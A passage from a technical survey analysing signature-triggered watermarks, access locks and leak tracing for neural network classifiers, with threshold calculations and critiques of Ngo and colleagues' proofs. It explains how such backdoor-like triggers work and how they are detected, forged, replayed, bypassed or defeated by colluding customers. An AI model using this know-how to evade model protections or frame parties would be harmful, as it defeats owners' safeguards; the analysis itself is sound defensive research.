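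The two accounts are consistent if the owner uses the keyed hash only to compute the label, writes the label into the message as y, and then signs the message. Ngo and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it would keep every secret out of the model.

### How many matches are enough?

Ngo and colleagues write that high accuracy on the trigger set lets the owner claim the model "with high confidence", without saying how high. A threshold is easy to work out. Suppose the owner fixed the labels without reference to the suspect's model, and the model is innocent. Each hash-derived label then agrees with the model's answer with probability 1/c. The chance of at least t matches in 100 is

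P(t) = Σ C(100, i) (1/c)ⁱ (1 − 1/c)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from t to 100,

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 100 triggers.

| Matches required | Chance for an innocent model, 10 classes | Chance for an innocent model, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 0.55 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 20 | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | below 10⁻⁶⁴ |
| 50 | 6 × 10⁻²⁴ | below 10⁻⁶⁴ |
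| 65 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | below 10⁻⁶⁴ |

The formula treats the labels as random and the model's outputs as fixed, so it holds even for a model that outputs "truck" for every handwritten digit. It also explains the scores obtained without valid signatures. A ten-class model gets 14 or more matches by chance about one time in eight, and a 1,000-class model gets no matches about 90% of the time.

Cryptographers often ask for a failure probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Yao, Song and Jin, in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, apply this standard to a 256-bit mark stored in a model's weights, and require 88.29% of the bits to match. For 100 triggers, the same standard requires 65 matches with ten classes and 20 with 1,000 classes. A genuine copy matches on all 100 triggers if their signatures arrive intact, so with ten classes it still passes if up to 35 signatures are damaged.

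Adi and colleagues used a cruder estimate, Hoeffding's inequality, to decide how many triggers an owner needs. Their printed formula cannot be right, because its denominator, 1/c + ε − 1, is negative for any reasonably accurate model (ε is the fraction of triggers the model may miss). Worked through again, the inequality says that

k ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/c)²)

triggers are enough to keep the chance of a false match below 2⁻ᵏ. For ten classes, ε = 0.1 and k = 128, this comes to 70, so their choice of 100 was large enough.

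### Testing the three security claims

Ngo and colleagues claim that outsiders with black-box access cannot detect the watermark, that nobody without the key can replicate it, and that it persists through any modification of the classifier.

Their proof of undetectability describes the model's output as

y = f(x) if key ≠ sk, and y = V(x, σ) if key = sk,

where f is the classifier and V is the verifier. Anyone without the signing key receives f(x), they argue, and so sees exactly what an unmarked model would return. But the model never receives the signing key. It receives an input and a signature, and it switches when the signature is valid. The auditor has no signing key either, so by this formula the auditor would always get f(x) and the test could never work.

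The proof can be repaired by making the switch depend on whether Verify accepts. It must then also show that an outsider cannot produce a valid signature, which follows from strong unforgeability, as in the original argument of Goldwasser and colleagues. The repaired lemma covers outsiders who have never seen a signed trigger.

That condition fails for the suspect as soon as the auditor runs the test, because the suspect's server receives all 100 signed triggers. The suspect can resend one of them with a single bit of the signature altered and see the model's answer change. The suspect can therefore detect the watermark without ever opening the file.

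On replication, the paper remarks, without a separate proof, that a user without sk cannot produce a valid signature for a trigger, even if they know that the watermark exists. This follows from unforgeability and remains true after the suspect has seen the signed triggers. The watermark is also safer than the image attack by the same group, in which an outsider could copy the hidden message and signature onto another picture. Here the signed message includes the image, so a signature copied onto a different trigger fails, although the suspect can still replay the original 100 signed triggers.

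The persistence proof shows that the watermark still works when a modified classifier C′ replaces the original, because the verifier is a separate component. The proof does not cover the case where a thief deletes the verifier.

This separation also makes the watermark weaker evidence of ownership. The proof would still succeed if C′ were a classifier with random weights, or one that somebody else had trained. A successful test therefore shows that the suspect's service contains the owner's verifier, but not that the classifier next to it is the owner's. In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the mark is in the same weights that classify inputs, so it is at least tied to the network the owner trained.

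### Getting the signature into the suspect's service

The auditor has to deliver the signatures, but a typical image service accepts only images. In the watermark experiment, Ngo and colleagues supply the signatures separately from the triggers. A thief who builds a service around a stolen network has no reason to give customers a field for signatures. Without that field, the verifier would never receive a signature, and the test would fail even though the thief had deleted nothing.

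The owner could instead hide the signature in the image, as Ngo and colleagues do in their attack. The verifier then needs a decoder, and the signed message must leave out the bits that hold the signature. An ImageNet-sized image can hold a Dilithium2 signature in its lowest bits, but a CIFAR-10 image is too small.

A trigger for an ownership test does not have to look normal, unlike an attacker's picture. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 bytes, so the 2,420-byte signature fits if it replaces most of the picture, leaving 652 bytes for the label and a small piece of image. The result would look mostly like static, and a suspect who screens for odd inputs could reject it. The shorter Ed25519 signature fits in the lowest bits of the pixel values, but a large quantum computer could forge it.

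Compressing or resizing the image would also destroy a hidden signature. A court could instead order the suspect to let the auditor query the model directly and pass in the signatures separately, but that would warn the suspect.

### False claims against an independent model

The threshold of 65 matches protects an innocent developer only if the claimant could not fit the triggers to the developer's model. With keyed-hash labels, fitting them takes little work. *ROSE* (2022) analyzes a scheme with the same rule, where the label is a keyed hash of the trigger modulo the number of classes. A false claimant first alters an image so that the model assigns it some class y, then flips the lowest bit of randomly chosen pixels until the hash also gives y. These flips hardly ever affect the model's answer, but they change the hash completely, so each trigger takes about as many attempts as there are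 classes. For 100 triggers, that is roughly 1,000 hash computations with ten classes and 100,000 with 1,000 classes, either of which an ordinary computer can do in a minute or so.

Signing the triggers does not by itself prevent this, because the claimant can sign the altered images with their own key. The innocent model will still return the matching answers, since the signatures don't affect its output.

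A dated commitment prevents this because the claimant has to fix the triggers before the other model exists, but it does not stop a claimant who prepares triggers that will fool future models. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the accuser trains a model on data similar to the victim's, then computes adversarial examples that fool this model and several others at once. Such examples often fool models that the accuser has never seen. The accuser obtains a dated commitment to the images and waits for somebody else to launch a competing service.

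The attack worked against Adi and colleagues' scheme even when the victim had used different training data and a different architecture. The victims' models matched 94.3% of the false triggers on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on a ten-class selection from ImageNet, both above the 65 matches calculated earlier. Amazon's commercial face-recognition service, Rekognition, matched 68.4%. Once the accuser had trained the helper models, preparing 100 triggers took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

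Adi and colleagues' proof does not cover this attack because it assumes that an accurate model rarely errs on ordinary images and labels meaningless ones at random, and adversarial examples break both assumptions. Keyed-hash labels offered little protection either. When Liu and colleagues attacked DAWN, a watermark that uses HMAC to choose which wrong label to return, victims' models matched 69.3% and 87.6% of the triggers in the same two tests. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar false claims against fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its existing behavior without planting a mark. In those claims too, the accuser registered the evidence with a trusted third party in advance.

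Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject any trigger set that those models match too. The judge could also choose the triggers, but for a trained watermark the judge would have to do this before the owner releases the model, and again for every new model.

Other designs leave the claimant less freedom. In *ChainMarks* (2025), the owner generates all the trigger images by repeatedly applying a hash function to one random seed, then cuts their digital signature into pieces to get the labels. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) adapts the scheme of Adi and colleagues in a similar way, generating both triggers and labels from a secret key. If the judge checks that a claimant followed such a rule, the claimant can only try new keys, not adjust one image at a time. Even trying 2⁶⁴ keys would then raise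 the chance of a false match from 2⁻¹²⁸ to at most 2⁻⁶⁴.

The same idea has also been applied to language models, though with weaker thresholds. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) hashes a set of questions together to choose each answer from a list of 256, so changing one question changes the answers assigned to all of them. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) applies the method with ten questions and counts two matches as proof. If an unrelated model matches each answer with probability 1/256, it gets at least two matches about once in 1,500 cases. A claimant who already knows the model's answers could therefore expect to find a matching set after about 1,500 attempts, so this method also needs a dated record.

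A signature check allows a stronger test than any of these, although Ngo and colleagues do not propose it. The auditor sends every trigger twice, once with its valid signature and once with one bit of the signature changed. A model with the owner's verifier gives the trigger label when the signature is valid and the classifier's ordinary answer when it is not. An innocent model will almost always give the same answer both times, however carefully the accuser prepared the images. Ngo and colleagues already report such a comparison, in which the trigger score fell from 100% to chance when the signatures were invalid.

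The auditor could also choose new images and labels during the dispute and ask the owner to sign them. This is possible because a verifier accepts any properly signed message, whereas a trained watermark responds only to the triggers it was trained on. The owner would not need to keep a trigger set secret, and each dispute could use fresh evidence. The label must be part of the signed message, because a model with a stored list of 100 labels would have none for a new image.

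### When two people claim the same model

None of these tests can settle a dispute with a thief who holds a copy of the model. The thief can generate a key pair, attach a second verifier, and pass any test the owner can pass. If the thief leaves the original verifier in place, both the owner's claim and the thief's succeed.

Researchers working on trained watermarks have proposed settling such disputes by asking each side for a version of the model without the other's mark. According to Yao and colleagues, the real owner can supply a model with only the original mark, but the thief cannot remove that mark and so has only models with both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) accepts this reasoning but points out that a determined thief would remove the owner's mark before adding another.

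Adi and colleagues planted a second set of 100 triggers in a network that already had a watermark from its original training. When they trained the network further, it still recognized the original triggers, but its accuracy on the new ones dropped sharply. A judge might use this difference to tell which watermark came first.

Neither argument works for an attached verifier. The thief can detach the owner's verifier and present a model that contains only the thief's. Further training does not reveal which verifier is older, because it changes neither of them.

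The judge therefore has to rely on dates. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the owner commits to their identity, the model, the triggers and the labels, and gets the commitment time-stamped. If two claims pass, the earlier one wins. A thief cannot make a mark for a model before obtaining it, so an owner who registers before releasing the model will have the earlier date.

With a signature-based watermark, the owner should also commit to the verification key, so that nobody can later swap in a different one. Committing to the classifier itself is especially important, because the signature test does not show who trained a classifier. The judge can open the registered classifier and compare its answers with the suspect classifier's on ordinary inputs. If the two make the same unusual mistakes, the judge has evidence of copying that the signature test cannot provide.

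A registration date shows only who registered first. An employee who copies the model before it is finished could register it before the owner does, so the owner should also register early versions, before many people have access to them.

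## Giving correct answers only to authorized users

An owner who keeps a model on their own servers can use a signature check to control who gets useful answers from it. In the attack and the watermark, the model returns the classifier's answer unless the query comes with a valid signature. Ngo and colleagues reverse the selector for user authentication. If f(x) is the classifier's list of scores for an image x, and σ is a signature on a message m taken from the query, the model returns

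f(x) if Verify(vk, m, σ) accepts,

Alter(f(x)) otherwise.

Authorized users get the classifier's unaltered scores, and everyone else gets altered ones. This should also make it harder for outsiders to train an imitation.

### A lock that anyone can notice

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof of undetectability no longer applies, because it requires the clean and modified models to give the same answers to anyone without a valid signature. Here their answers to almost all such queries differ. An outsider can tell the models apart by submitting one labelled photograph from CIFAR-10 and guessing that the model is locked if the answer is wrong. The clean classifier is right 92.26% of the time and the locked one 9.91% of the time, so this test has an advantage of 0.82, while undetectability requires the advantage to be negligible.

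Ngo and colleagues conclude that all three protective uses are provably undetectable, but their only lemma on undetectability concerns the watermark. This gap matters little for authentication, which works whether or not people know about it. The owner needs unforgeability, but that guarantee covers only the verifier's decision. It does not show that the altered scores hide the classifier's answer from unauthorized users.

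### From a batch of images to an answer

Users often submit images in batches. The protocol handles each batch as follows:

1. The user submits the images together with their signing key, sk.
2. The system converts the first image into a string of bytes, m.
3. The system computes σ = Sign(sk, m) with Dilithium2.
4. The verifier runs Verify(vk, m, σ).
5. If the verifier accepts, the system returns the classifier's scores for the whole batch. If not, it alters the scores of every image separately.

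To alter the scores of an image X, the system uses a procedure that Ngo and colleagues call Algorithm 2. It computes

l = HMAC(sk, Encode(X)) mod c,

where c is the number of classes and Encode turns the image into bytes. It then finds the class with the highest score and swaps that score with the score of class l. To save time, Encode reads only a small square in the top left corner, with coordinates from 0 to 5.

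| Classifier | Accuracy with a wrong key | Random guessing | Accuracy with the right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.91% | 10% | 92.26% |
| ImageNet | 0.09% | 0.1% | 80.11% |

Both results follow from the design. With the right key, the system does not change the scores, so accuracy matches that of the clean model. With a wrong key, the highest score always ends up in class l, which has a 1/c chance of being the correct class, so even a perfect classifier would be right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Ngo and colleagues call the altered outputs "garbage", but they measured only how often the top class was correct and did not try to recover the real answer from the other scores.

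They also don't say whose key goes into the hash. If it is the key that the user submitted, an outsider knows it and can work out l in advance. If it is a secret of the owner's, the system has to store it, which is reasonable on the owner's server but not in a copy that a customer can open.

### A signing key used as a password

A signature normally lets people prove that they hold a secret key without revealing it. In this protocol, the user sends the key with every query, and the system uses it to make a signature, which the verifier then checks. This only tests whether the submitted key matches the stored verification key, so a password would work just as well.

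Ngo and colleagues' guarantees assume that adversaries cannot get the secret signing key, but their protocol sends it to the server with every batch. An intruder could collect users' keys from the server or its log files, and an attacker could also get them by tricking users into logging in to a fake copy of the service. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for logging in to online services, require public-key cryptography at the highest level of assurance so that someone who breaks into the verifier does not obtain users' secrets. A service that receives every user's signing key loses this protection.

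Letting users sign on their own computers would solve this problem, but the signature would still cover only the first image. Someone who records one signed image could put it at the front of a batch of 128, add 127 pictures of their own, and get correct answers to all of them. They could do this as often as they liked, because nothing in the description makes a signature expire. NIST calls a login process replay-resistant if an attacker can't practically get in by recording and resending an old message. Passwords fail this test because the user sends the same one every time, and a signature that covers only an image fails it for much the same reason.

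Ngo and colleagues do not make clear whether the signed message, like the hashed one, includes only the corner of the image. If so, an outsider can paste the corner of a signed image onto any other picture and reuse the signature. The pasted square would cover at most 36 pixels, out of 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image or 50,176 in a resized ImageNet image, so it usually would not change the classifier's answer.

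### Signing a fresh challenge

The standard remedy is challenge and response, in which the server sends a random number and the user signs it together with the query. A version for image batches could work like this:

1. The server sends the user a nonce N, a random number for one-time use. NIST asks for at least 64 bits.
2. The user computes a digest of all k images in the batch, d = H(x₁ ‖ x₂ ‖ … ‖ xₖ), where H is an ordinary hash function.
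3. The user's own computer signs the message (user, model, N, d) and sends the signature with the images.
4. The server checks that it issued N to this user and has not accepted it before. It recomputes d from the images it received and verifies the signature with the user's public key.
5. If everything matches, the server marks N as used and returns the classifier's answers. Otherwise it returns an error.

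The signing key never leaves the user's computer. The signature covers the whole batch because changing, adding or removing an image changes the digest. Replaying a recorded query fails because the server accepts each nonce only once.

This version also has a proof by reduction. To get a batch of their own accepted, an outsider must either forge a signature on a new message or find two batches with the same digest. Strong unforgeability rules out the forgery, and a collision-resistant hash function makes finding two such batches infeasible.

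A fake service could still pass the real server's challenge to a user and forward the signed reply. It would gain only the answers to that user's own images, but NIST describes a way to prevent even this. The user also signs an identifier of their encrypted connection. The real server's connection to the fake service has a different identifier, so the server rejects the reply.

### What the altered scores reveal

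If the service returns only the class with the highest score, that class is always l after the swap. Since l depends only on the key and the corner of the image, the reply reveals nothing about the classifier's answer. Sending the same image again doesn't help, because the hash gives the same l each time.

If the service returns all the scores, the swap hides very little. It changes the scores of at most two classes, so at least 998 of the 1,000 ImageNet scores stay the same. The class with the second-highest score usually keeps that score, and this class is often similar to the correct one.

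An outsider can also find the right class exactly by comparing replies. Ngo and colleagues do not discuss this attack, but an invented classifier with four classes is enough to show how it works:

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's real scores | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| First reply (the hash picks horse) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Second reply (the hash picks dog) | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

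The outsider submits a picture of a cat without a valid key and gets the first reply. They then change the lowest bit of one pixel in the top left corner and submit the picture again. The change produces a new hash but hardly affects the classifier's scores, so the table leaves out that effect.

Horse and dog each have the top score once, because the hash picked them. Frog's score stays the same. Only cat's score changes without ever being the highest, so cat must have swapped scores with horse in the first reply and with dog in the second. The outsider now knows that the classifier's answer is cat and can undo the swap to get all four real scores.

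The same comparison works with any larger number of classes, provided the hash picks two different wrong classes and their scores are not almost equal. If the hash picks the right class for one of the replies, the swap changes nothing in that reply, and only two classes have different scores in the two replies. The outsider can then tell which of the two is right from another query for which the hash picks a third class. If the system hashes the key that the user submitted, the outsider can send the same image with different made-up keys instead of changing the image.

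An outsider can therefore get the full scores by sending two or three queries per image instead of one. This is possible because the classifier computes the correct scores before the system disguises them. In *LymphNode*, Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) trained imitations of a CIFAR-10 classifier from its replies to compare defenses that alter the final scores with one that interferes earlier. With 50,000 queries, the imitation of an undefended classifier reached 85.24% accuracy. Two existing defenses that alter the scores reduced this to 45.66% and 48.25%, but the imitations were still improving as the number of queries grew. Their own method disturbs the network's internal features, so the network never computes the right answer for an unauthorized user. Against that method, the imitations' accuracy stayed between 13.71% and 15.28%, however many queries were used.

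For a hosted service, the simplest solution is to return an error and no scores. This is also safer for honest users, because if a damaged file or an expired key makes their signature fail, the original protocol gives them wrong answers without telling them.

### Checking inside the model or in front of it

A neural network cannot run a challenge-and-response protocol by itself. It computes a fixed function of its input, so it cannot generate random nonces or record which ones it has accepted. The server software around it has to do both, and that software can just as easily check the signature before passing the query to the model.

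If outsiders can reach the model only through that software, a second check inside the model adds nothing. The software can check the same signatures and reject a query without running the classifier, whereas Algorithm 2 runs the whole classifier even for people who have not paid. Checking in the software also makes customers easier to manage. A verifier inside the model would need every customer's public key, so the owner would have to edit the model whenever somebody joined. The owner could instead store only their own key in the model and sign each customer's public key, but canceling access would still require an up-to-date list.

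A check built into the network can help if somebody bypasses the server software, for example through a connection an administrator left open by mistake. It is more useful when the model runs on a customer's device, where the owner has no server to reject queries. Pei and colleagues designed LymphNode for such devices. It disturbs the network's features by default and cancels the disturbance when an image carries a 32-bit credential, which the user hides in the image by slightly changing its pixels. With the strongest disturbance, a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 was right 10.6% of the time without the credential and 94.5% with it. The check added about one millisecond per image.

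The credential is much easier to guess than a signature. Pei and colleagues put the probability that a random image passes at 2⁻³², or about one in four billion. Their locked network processed 5,875 images per second on a laptop's graphics processor, so someone trying random images at that speed would need about eight days on average to find one that works. The method also works only if nobody has tampered with the software, and the researchers acknowledge that an adversary who can rewrite the model could bypass the check.

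The verifier in Ngo and colleagues' design has the same weakness, because the classifier works without it. An internal check gives more protection if the network needs the key to compute its answers. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a lock, called KeyObf. The owner multiplies the weights of one layer by a secret factor α, so a later layer has to multiply its signals by 1/α to correct them. The model file contains only part of this correction. If α is 0.2, the correction is 5, which the owner might split into 0.25, stored in the model, and 20, sent to authorized users in encrypted form. Without the 20, the signals leaving the later layer are 20 times too weak.

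When Song and colleagues bypassed the login check, a version with the complete corrections in the file worked normally, as Ngo and colleagues' classifier would without its verifier. The version with the missing factors gave invalid outputs. Other locks get a similar effect through training. In *CHIP* (2025), for example, special layers work properly only with a registered user's "passport".

But the missing factors can be easier to find than a cryptographic key, because a nearly correct factor works almost as well as the right one. In a network with ten factors, Song and colleagues recovered at least 90% of the original accuracy in all three attempts, using 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 trial settings. With 88 or more factors, the same search never got above 10.3% accuracy. A better search might still succeed, especially if the searcher can use the weights. All authorized users also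 decrypt the same factors, so a single user who publishes them unlocks the model for everyone.

KeyObf nearly doubled the average running time, from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds. The missing factors accounted for only about 1.3 milliseconds of the increase, and the rest came mainly from other changes that disguise the model's weights and structure.

An owner can also put the check in the software environment that runs the model on the device. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes a system that lets the owner limit how many queries a device may run, or how often. The complete system, which also produces a proof that the device ran the right model on genuine input, adds 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to the running time.

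## Tracing a leaked copy to the customer who received it

An ownership test gives the same result for every copy of a model, so it cannot show which customer's copy leaked. Ngo and colleagues therefore make each copy give a unique set of answers to the trigger images. The owner then looks for the customer whose copy's answers match those of the suspect model.

### One trigger set, a different label list for each customer

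The owner prepares the copies in three steps:

1. Choose one trigger set for all customers.
2. Give customer i a secret key skᵢ, and hash every trigger with that key to get the customer's label list, Lᵢ.
3. Put the matching verification key, vkᵢ, into the verifier of copy i and deliver the copy.

Copy i returns the label from Lᵢ if the trigger it receives has a valid signature under skᵢ, and the classifier's ordinary answer if the trigger has any other signature.

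Ngo and colleagues first considered a separate trigger set for each customer, but worried about storage if the number of customers grew. A set of 100 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, takes up 78,400 bytes. Separate sets for a million customers would need about 78 gigabytes, while a shared set needs 78 kilobytes plus one key per customer, because the owner can recompute the labels. With only 100 customers, separate sets would need less than 8 megabytes, so sharing would save little.

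Sharing the triggers does not reduce the number of queries, because each copy responds only to its own customer's signatures. An owner who doesn't know the source of a leak has to try every customer's key, and sending all 100 triggers with each of 100 keys takes 10,000 queries. Dropping a customer at the first wrong answer takes far fewer. With ten classes, an innocent customer is ruled out after 1.1 queries on average. If the owner accuses a customer only after eight matches in a row, the search takes at most about 120 queries on average, and the chance of accusing an innocent customer is about one in a million. This shortcut works only if every signature arrives undamaged.

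### The simulation with 100 customers

Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 customers, each with their own copy of a ResNet-18 classifier. They recorded each copy's answers to 100 triggers and compared those answers with every customer's list.

| Classifier | Match with own list | Mean match with other lists | Highest match with another list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.04% | 23% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 0.10% | 2% |

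The perfect scores follow from the design, as they did for the watermark. Chance explains the highest scores on other customers' lists, even though 23% is more than twice the mean.

Copy i always gives the labels in Lᵢ, so it matches another customer's list Lⱼ only where the two lists happen to agree. With c classes, they agree on each trigger with probability 1/c, and the number of agreements in 100 triggers follows a binomial distribution. Pairing each of the 100 copies with the other 99 customers' lists gives 9,900 pairs. With ten classes, the probability of 23 or more agreements is 0.000114, so about 1.1 pairs should score that high and about 0.4 should reach 24. With 1,000 classes, about 46 pairs should have at least two agreements and about 1.5 should have at least three.

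Only 4,950 of these comparisons are distinct, because copy i matches Lⱼ exactly as often as copy j matches Lᵢ. If the simulation were repeated many times, the highest CIFAR-10 score would be 23% or more in about 43% of the runs, and the highest ImageNet score would be no more than 2% in nearly half of them. The results are therefore as expected from random labels. They show that the labeling works, but the simulation did not include a customer who altered a copy or combined it with another customer's.

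### How often would an innocent customer be accused?

In a real search, the owner submits customer j's signatures to a copy that may have come from customer i. The verifier rejects them, and the classifier's ordinary answers match Lⱼ with the same probability of 1/c per trigger. Let P(t) be the probability of at least t matches in 100, as calculated earlier for the ownership test. With N customers, N − 1 are innocent, so

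Pr[some innocent customer reaches t matches] ≤ (N − 1) · P(t).

The following thresholds keep this probability below one in a million:

| Customers | Matches required, 10 classes | Matches required, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 37 | 8 |

The threshold rises slowly because each additional match makes a coincidence several times less likely. An undamaged copy matches all 100 labels, so an owner with a million customers could require 50 matches and still trace a copy whose signature had been damaged enough to cause up to 50 mismatches. With ten classes, the chance of a false accusation would be below 10⁻¹⁷.

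This calculation covers only coincidence. It assumes that the owner fixed the keys and triggers before seeing the suspect's model, which a dated record can prove, and that nobody is trying to frame a customer.

### Who supplies the customer's key?

The test works only if the leaked copy still has its verifier, which a customer with the file can delete. It also needs signatures made with the customer's key. Ngo and colleagues report perfect scores, but they assume that customer i provides skᵢ, and a customer who has leaked a copy has good reason to refuse. The owner therefore has to keep every customer's key, or at least a set of signatures made with it.

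An owner who holds skᵢ can frame customer i by putting copy i on a public server, running the test with the stored key and presenting a perfect score. A judge cannot tell whether the owner or the customer released the copy, because both had the copy and the key.

In a better arrangement, the customer generates the key pair and gives the owner only vkᵢ. At delivery, the customer signs the trigger messages, including labels that the owner computed with a separate hash key, and signs a receipt that names vkᵢ. The owner can run the test later without the customer's help, but cannot sign anything else in the customer's name.

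This does not stop the owner from leaking copy i, because the owner built it. One customer can also frame another if the copies read the trigger label from the signed message. A customer who knows vkⱼ can replace vkᵢ with vkⱼ in their own copy and leak it, and the test will then identify customer j as the source. Owners should therefore use a separate key pair for tracking and keep its verification key confidential, although verification keys are normally safe to publish.

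Asymmetric fingerprinting is a more complete remedy. The buyer and seller run a protocol that reveals the marked copy only to the buyer. If the seller later finds that copy in circulation, they can extract evidence that they could not have fabricated and that a third party can check. Running such a protocol on a large network would probably take a lot of computation. A simpler option is a neutral registrar who generates the tracking keys, adds the verifiers, delivers the copies and runs the tests. The owner then has neither the key nor the finished copy, but everyone has to trust the registrar.

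Even this evidence would show only whose copy leaked. The customer could still say, perhaps truthfully, that somebody stole it.

### When customers compare their copies

Customers can also work together to hide where a copy came from. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw (1998) studied this problem for software, documents, music and video. Customers who compare their copies can find the marks where the copies differ, and then change them.

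The copies in Ngo and colleagues' scheme all contain the same classifier and differ only in the verifier's key and any stored labels. Two customers who compare their files line by line will therefore find the verifier at once.

Three customers can avoid being traced by running their copies side by side and returning the majority answer. If the owner submits a trigger signed with the first customer's key, the first copy returns its trigger label, but the other two return the classifier's ordinary answer and outvote it. The same happens with the other two customers' keys. The attack requires no forged signature and only black-box access to the copies, so the proofs do not rule it out. Two customers cannot outvote a trigger label, but their copies never disagree on ordinary inputs, so they can treat any disagreement as a test and return an error.

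The owner could defeat the vote by signing all triggers with one key that every copy accepts and giving each copy its own label list. The three copies would then usually return three different labels, none of them the ordinary answer. The owner would also need only one round of queries and none of the customers' keys. But the colluders would notice the disagreement, and could refuse to answer or choose any label.

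### Codes that catch at least one colluder

Fingerprinting codes limit what colluders can do by spreading each customer's mark over many positions. The codes rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders cannot change a position where all their copies are the same, because they cannot find it. Where their copies differ, they can choose among the versions they hold. The owner designs the code so that every possible mixture can still be traced to at least one colluder.

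Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, constructed codes whose length grows in proportion to

s² log(n/ε),

where n is the number of customers, s is the largest coalition the code must withstand and ε is the acceptable chance of error. Boneh and Shaw's codes were roughly the square of this length. Tardos also proved that no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor, at reasonable error rates. Doubling the size of the coalition therefore makes the code four times as long, while doubling the number of customers adds very little.

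*DeepMarks*, by Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2019), was an early use of such codes for neural networks, though its code comes from a different family. The owner assigns each customer a string of zeros and ones, treats every 0 as −1, and trains that customer's copy a little further so that the numbers appear in a secret combination of one layer's weights. The owner reads the string back by recomputing that combination and writing 1 for every value above 0.85 and 0 for the rest.

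In one example, two of seven customers have the strings 1100110 and 1110001. If they average their weights, positions where both have a 1 give 1, those where both have a 0 give −1, and those where they differ give 0. The owner reads a 1 only where both customers have one, which gives 1100000. No other pair of the seven strings gives this result, so the owner can identify both colluders.

In *DeepMarks*, Chen and colleagues tested a code for 31 customers that guarantees the identification of up to five colluders. They tried 1,000 random coalitions of each size and, for coalitions of up to five, identified every colluder and accused nobody else. When three customers averaged the marked layer of their copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the resulting model was 92.14% accurate, compared with 91.85% for the unmarked model. The code identified all three customers every time. An earlier watermarking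 method, which gave each customer an unrelated mark, identified the right coalition only 3.84% of the time.

The method needs the suspect's weights, which a rival service is unlikely to hand over. Detection was also much worse when colluders wrote new marks into the same layer before averaging. *ZK-Trace* (2026) adds that *DeepMarks* assumes the owner can read the string exactly, and that it gives no limit on false accusations for coalitions of arbitrary size.

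### Scoring customers from a model's answers

*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, 2023) uses a code that an owner can read from a network by querying it. As in Ngo and colleagues' protocol, all copies share one trigger set and each customer has their own labels, but here the network learns the labels in training and there is no signature check.

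For each trigger, the owner secretly picks a probability for every label, then draws each customer's label at random using those probabilities. When a suspect model returns a label that had probability p, the owner updates every customer's score:

- add √((1 − p)/p) if the customer has that label;
- subtract √(p/(1 − p)) if the customer does not.

If p, an innocent customer's chance of a match, is 0.1, a match adds 3 to the score and a mismatch subtracts one third. The expected change for an innocent customer is therefore 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0. Sharing a rare label with the suspect model counts for more than sharing a common one. Under the marking assumption, the merged model always returns a label that belongs to at least one colluder, so the colluders cannot keep all their scores near zero for long. The owner accuses anyone whose score passes a threshold.

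In tests on a small digit classifier, with 100 customers and one leaker, the owner needed 18 queries on average to identify the leaker. If every customer had separate triggers, the owner would have needed about 600 queries, because they would have had to test each customer in turn.

The marking assumption did not always hold. After two customers averaged their weights, the merged network gave a label that neither customer had for 4.3% of the triggers. This rose to 15.1% if they trained the merged network further and to 31.7% if they set 80% of the kernel weights to zero. The owner then needed more triggers, but Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González missed no coalitions in their tests, including coalitions of six.

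Larger networks are harder to trace. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026) found that averaging two copies of an ordinary image classifier removed most of the trigger labels but left its accuracy high. They studied federated learning, in which several organizations train a model together without pooling their data and a central server sends each of them a copy. To make the labels survive averaging, the server averages pairs of copies during training and adjusts them until the merged network returns one of the pair's two labels. It also adjusts the trigger images to make the labels easier to learn.

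The test used 20 participants, 250 triggers and a threshold meant to keep false accusations below one in a million. For a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the server identified at least one colluder in all 100 random coalitions of two and all 100 coalitions of five. For a different network trained on CIFAR-10, it identified at least one colluder in every pair but none in 54% of the coalitions of five.

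The theoretical limit on false accusations assumes that the triggers give independent evidence. Optimizing the triggers together may undermine that assumption. With one setting of the code, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues saw repeated false accusations against particular participants after colluders pruned and retrained a merged network. They chose a different setting for their main tests. An owner who optimizes triggers should therefore measure the false-accusation rate as well as calculate it.

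### Hot-Swap MarkBoard

Training a separate copy for each customer is slow if there are many. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, avoid this by training all the parts once and assembling each copy from them. They designed the method for models that run on phones and laptops.

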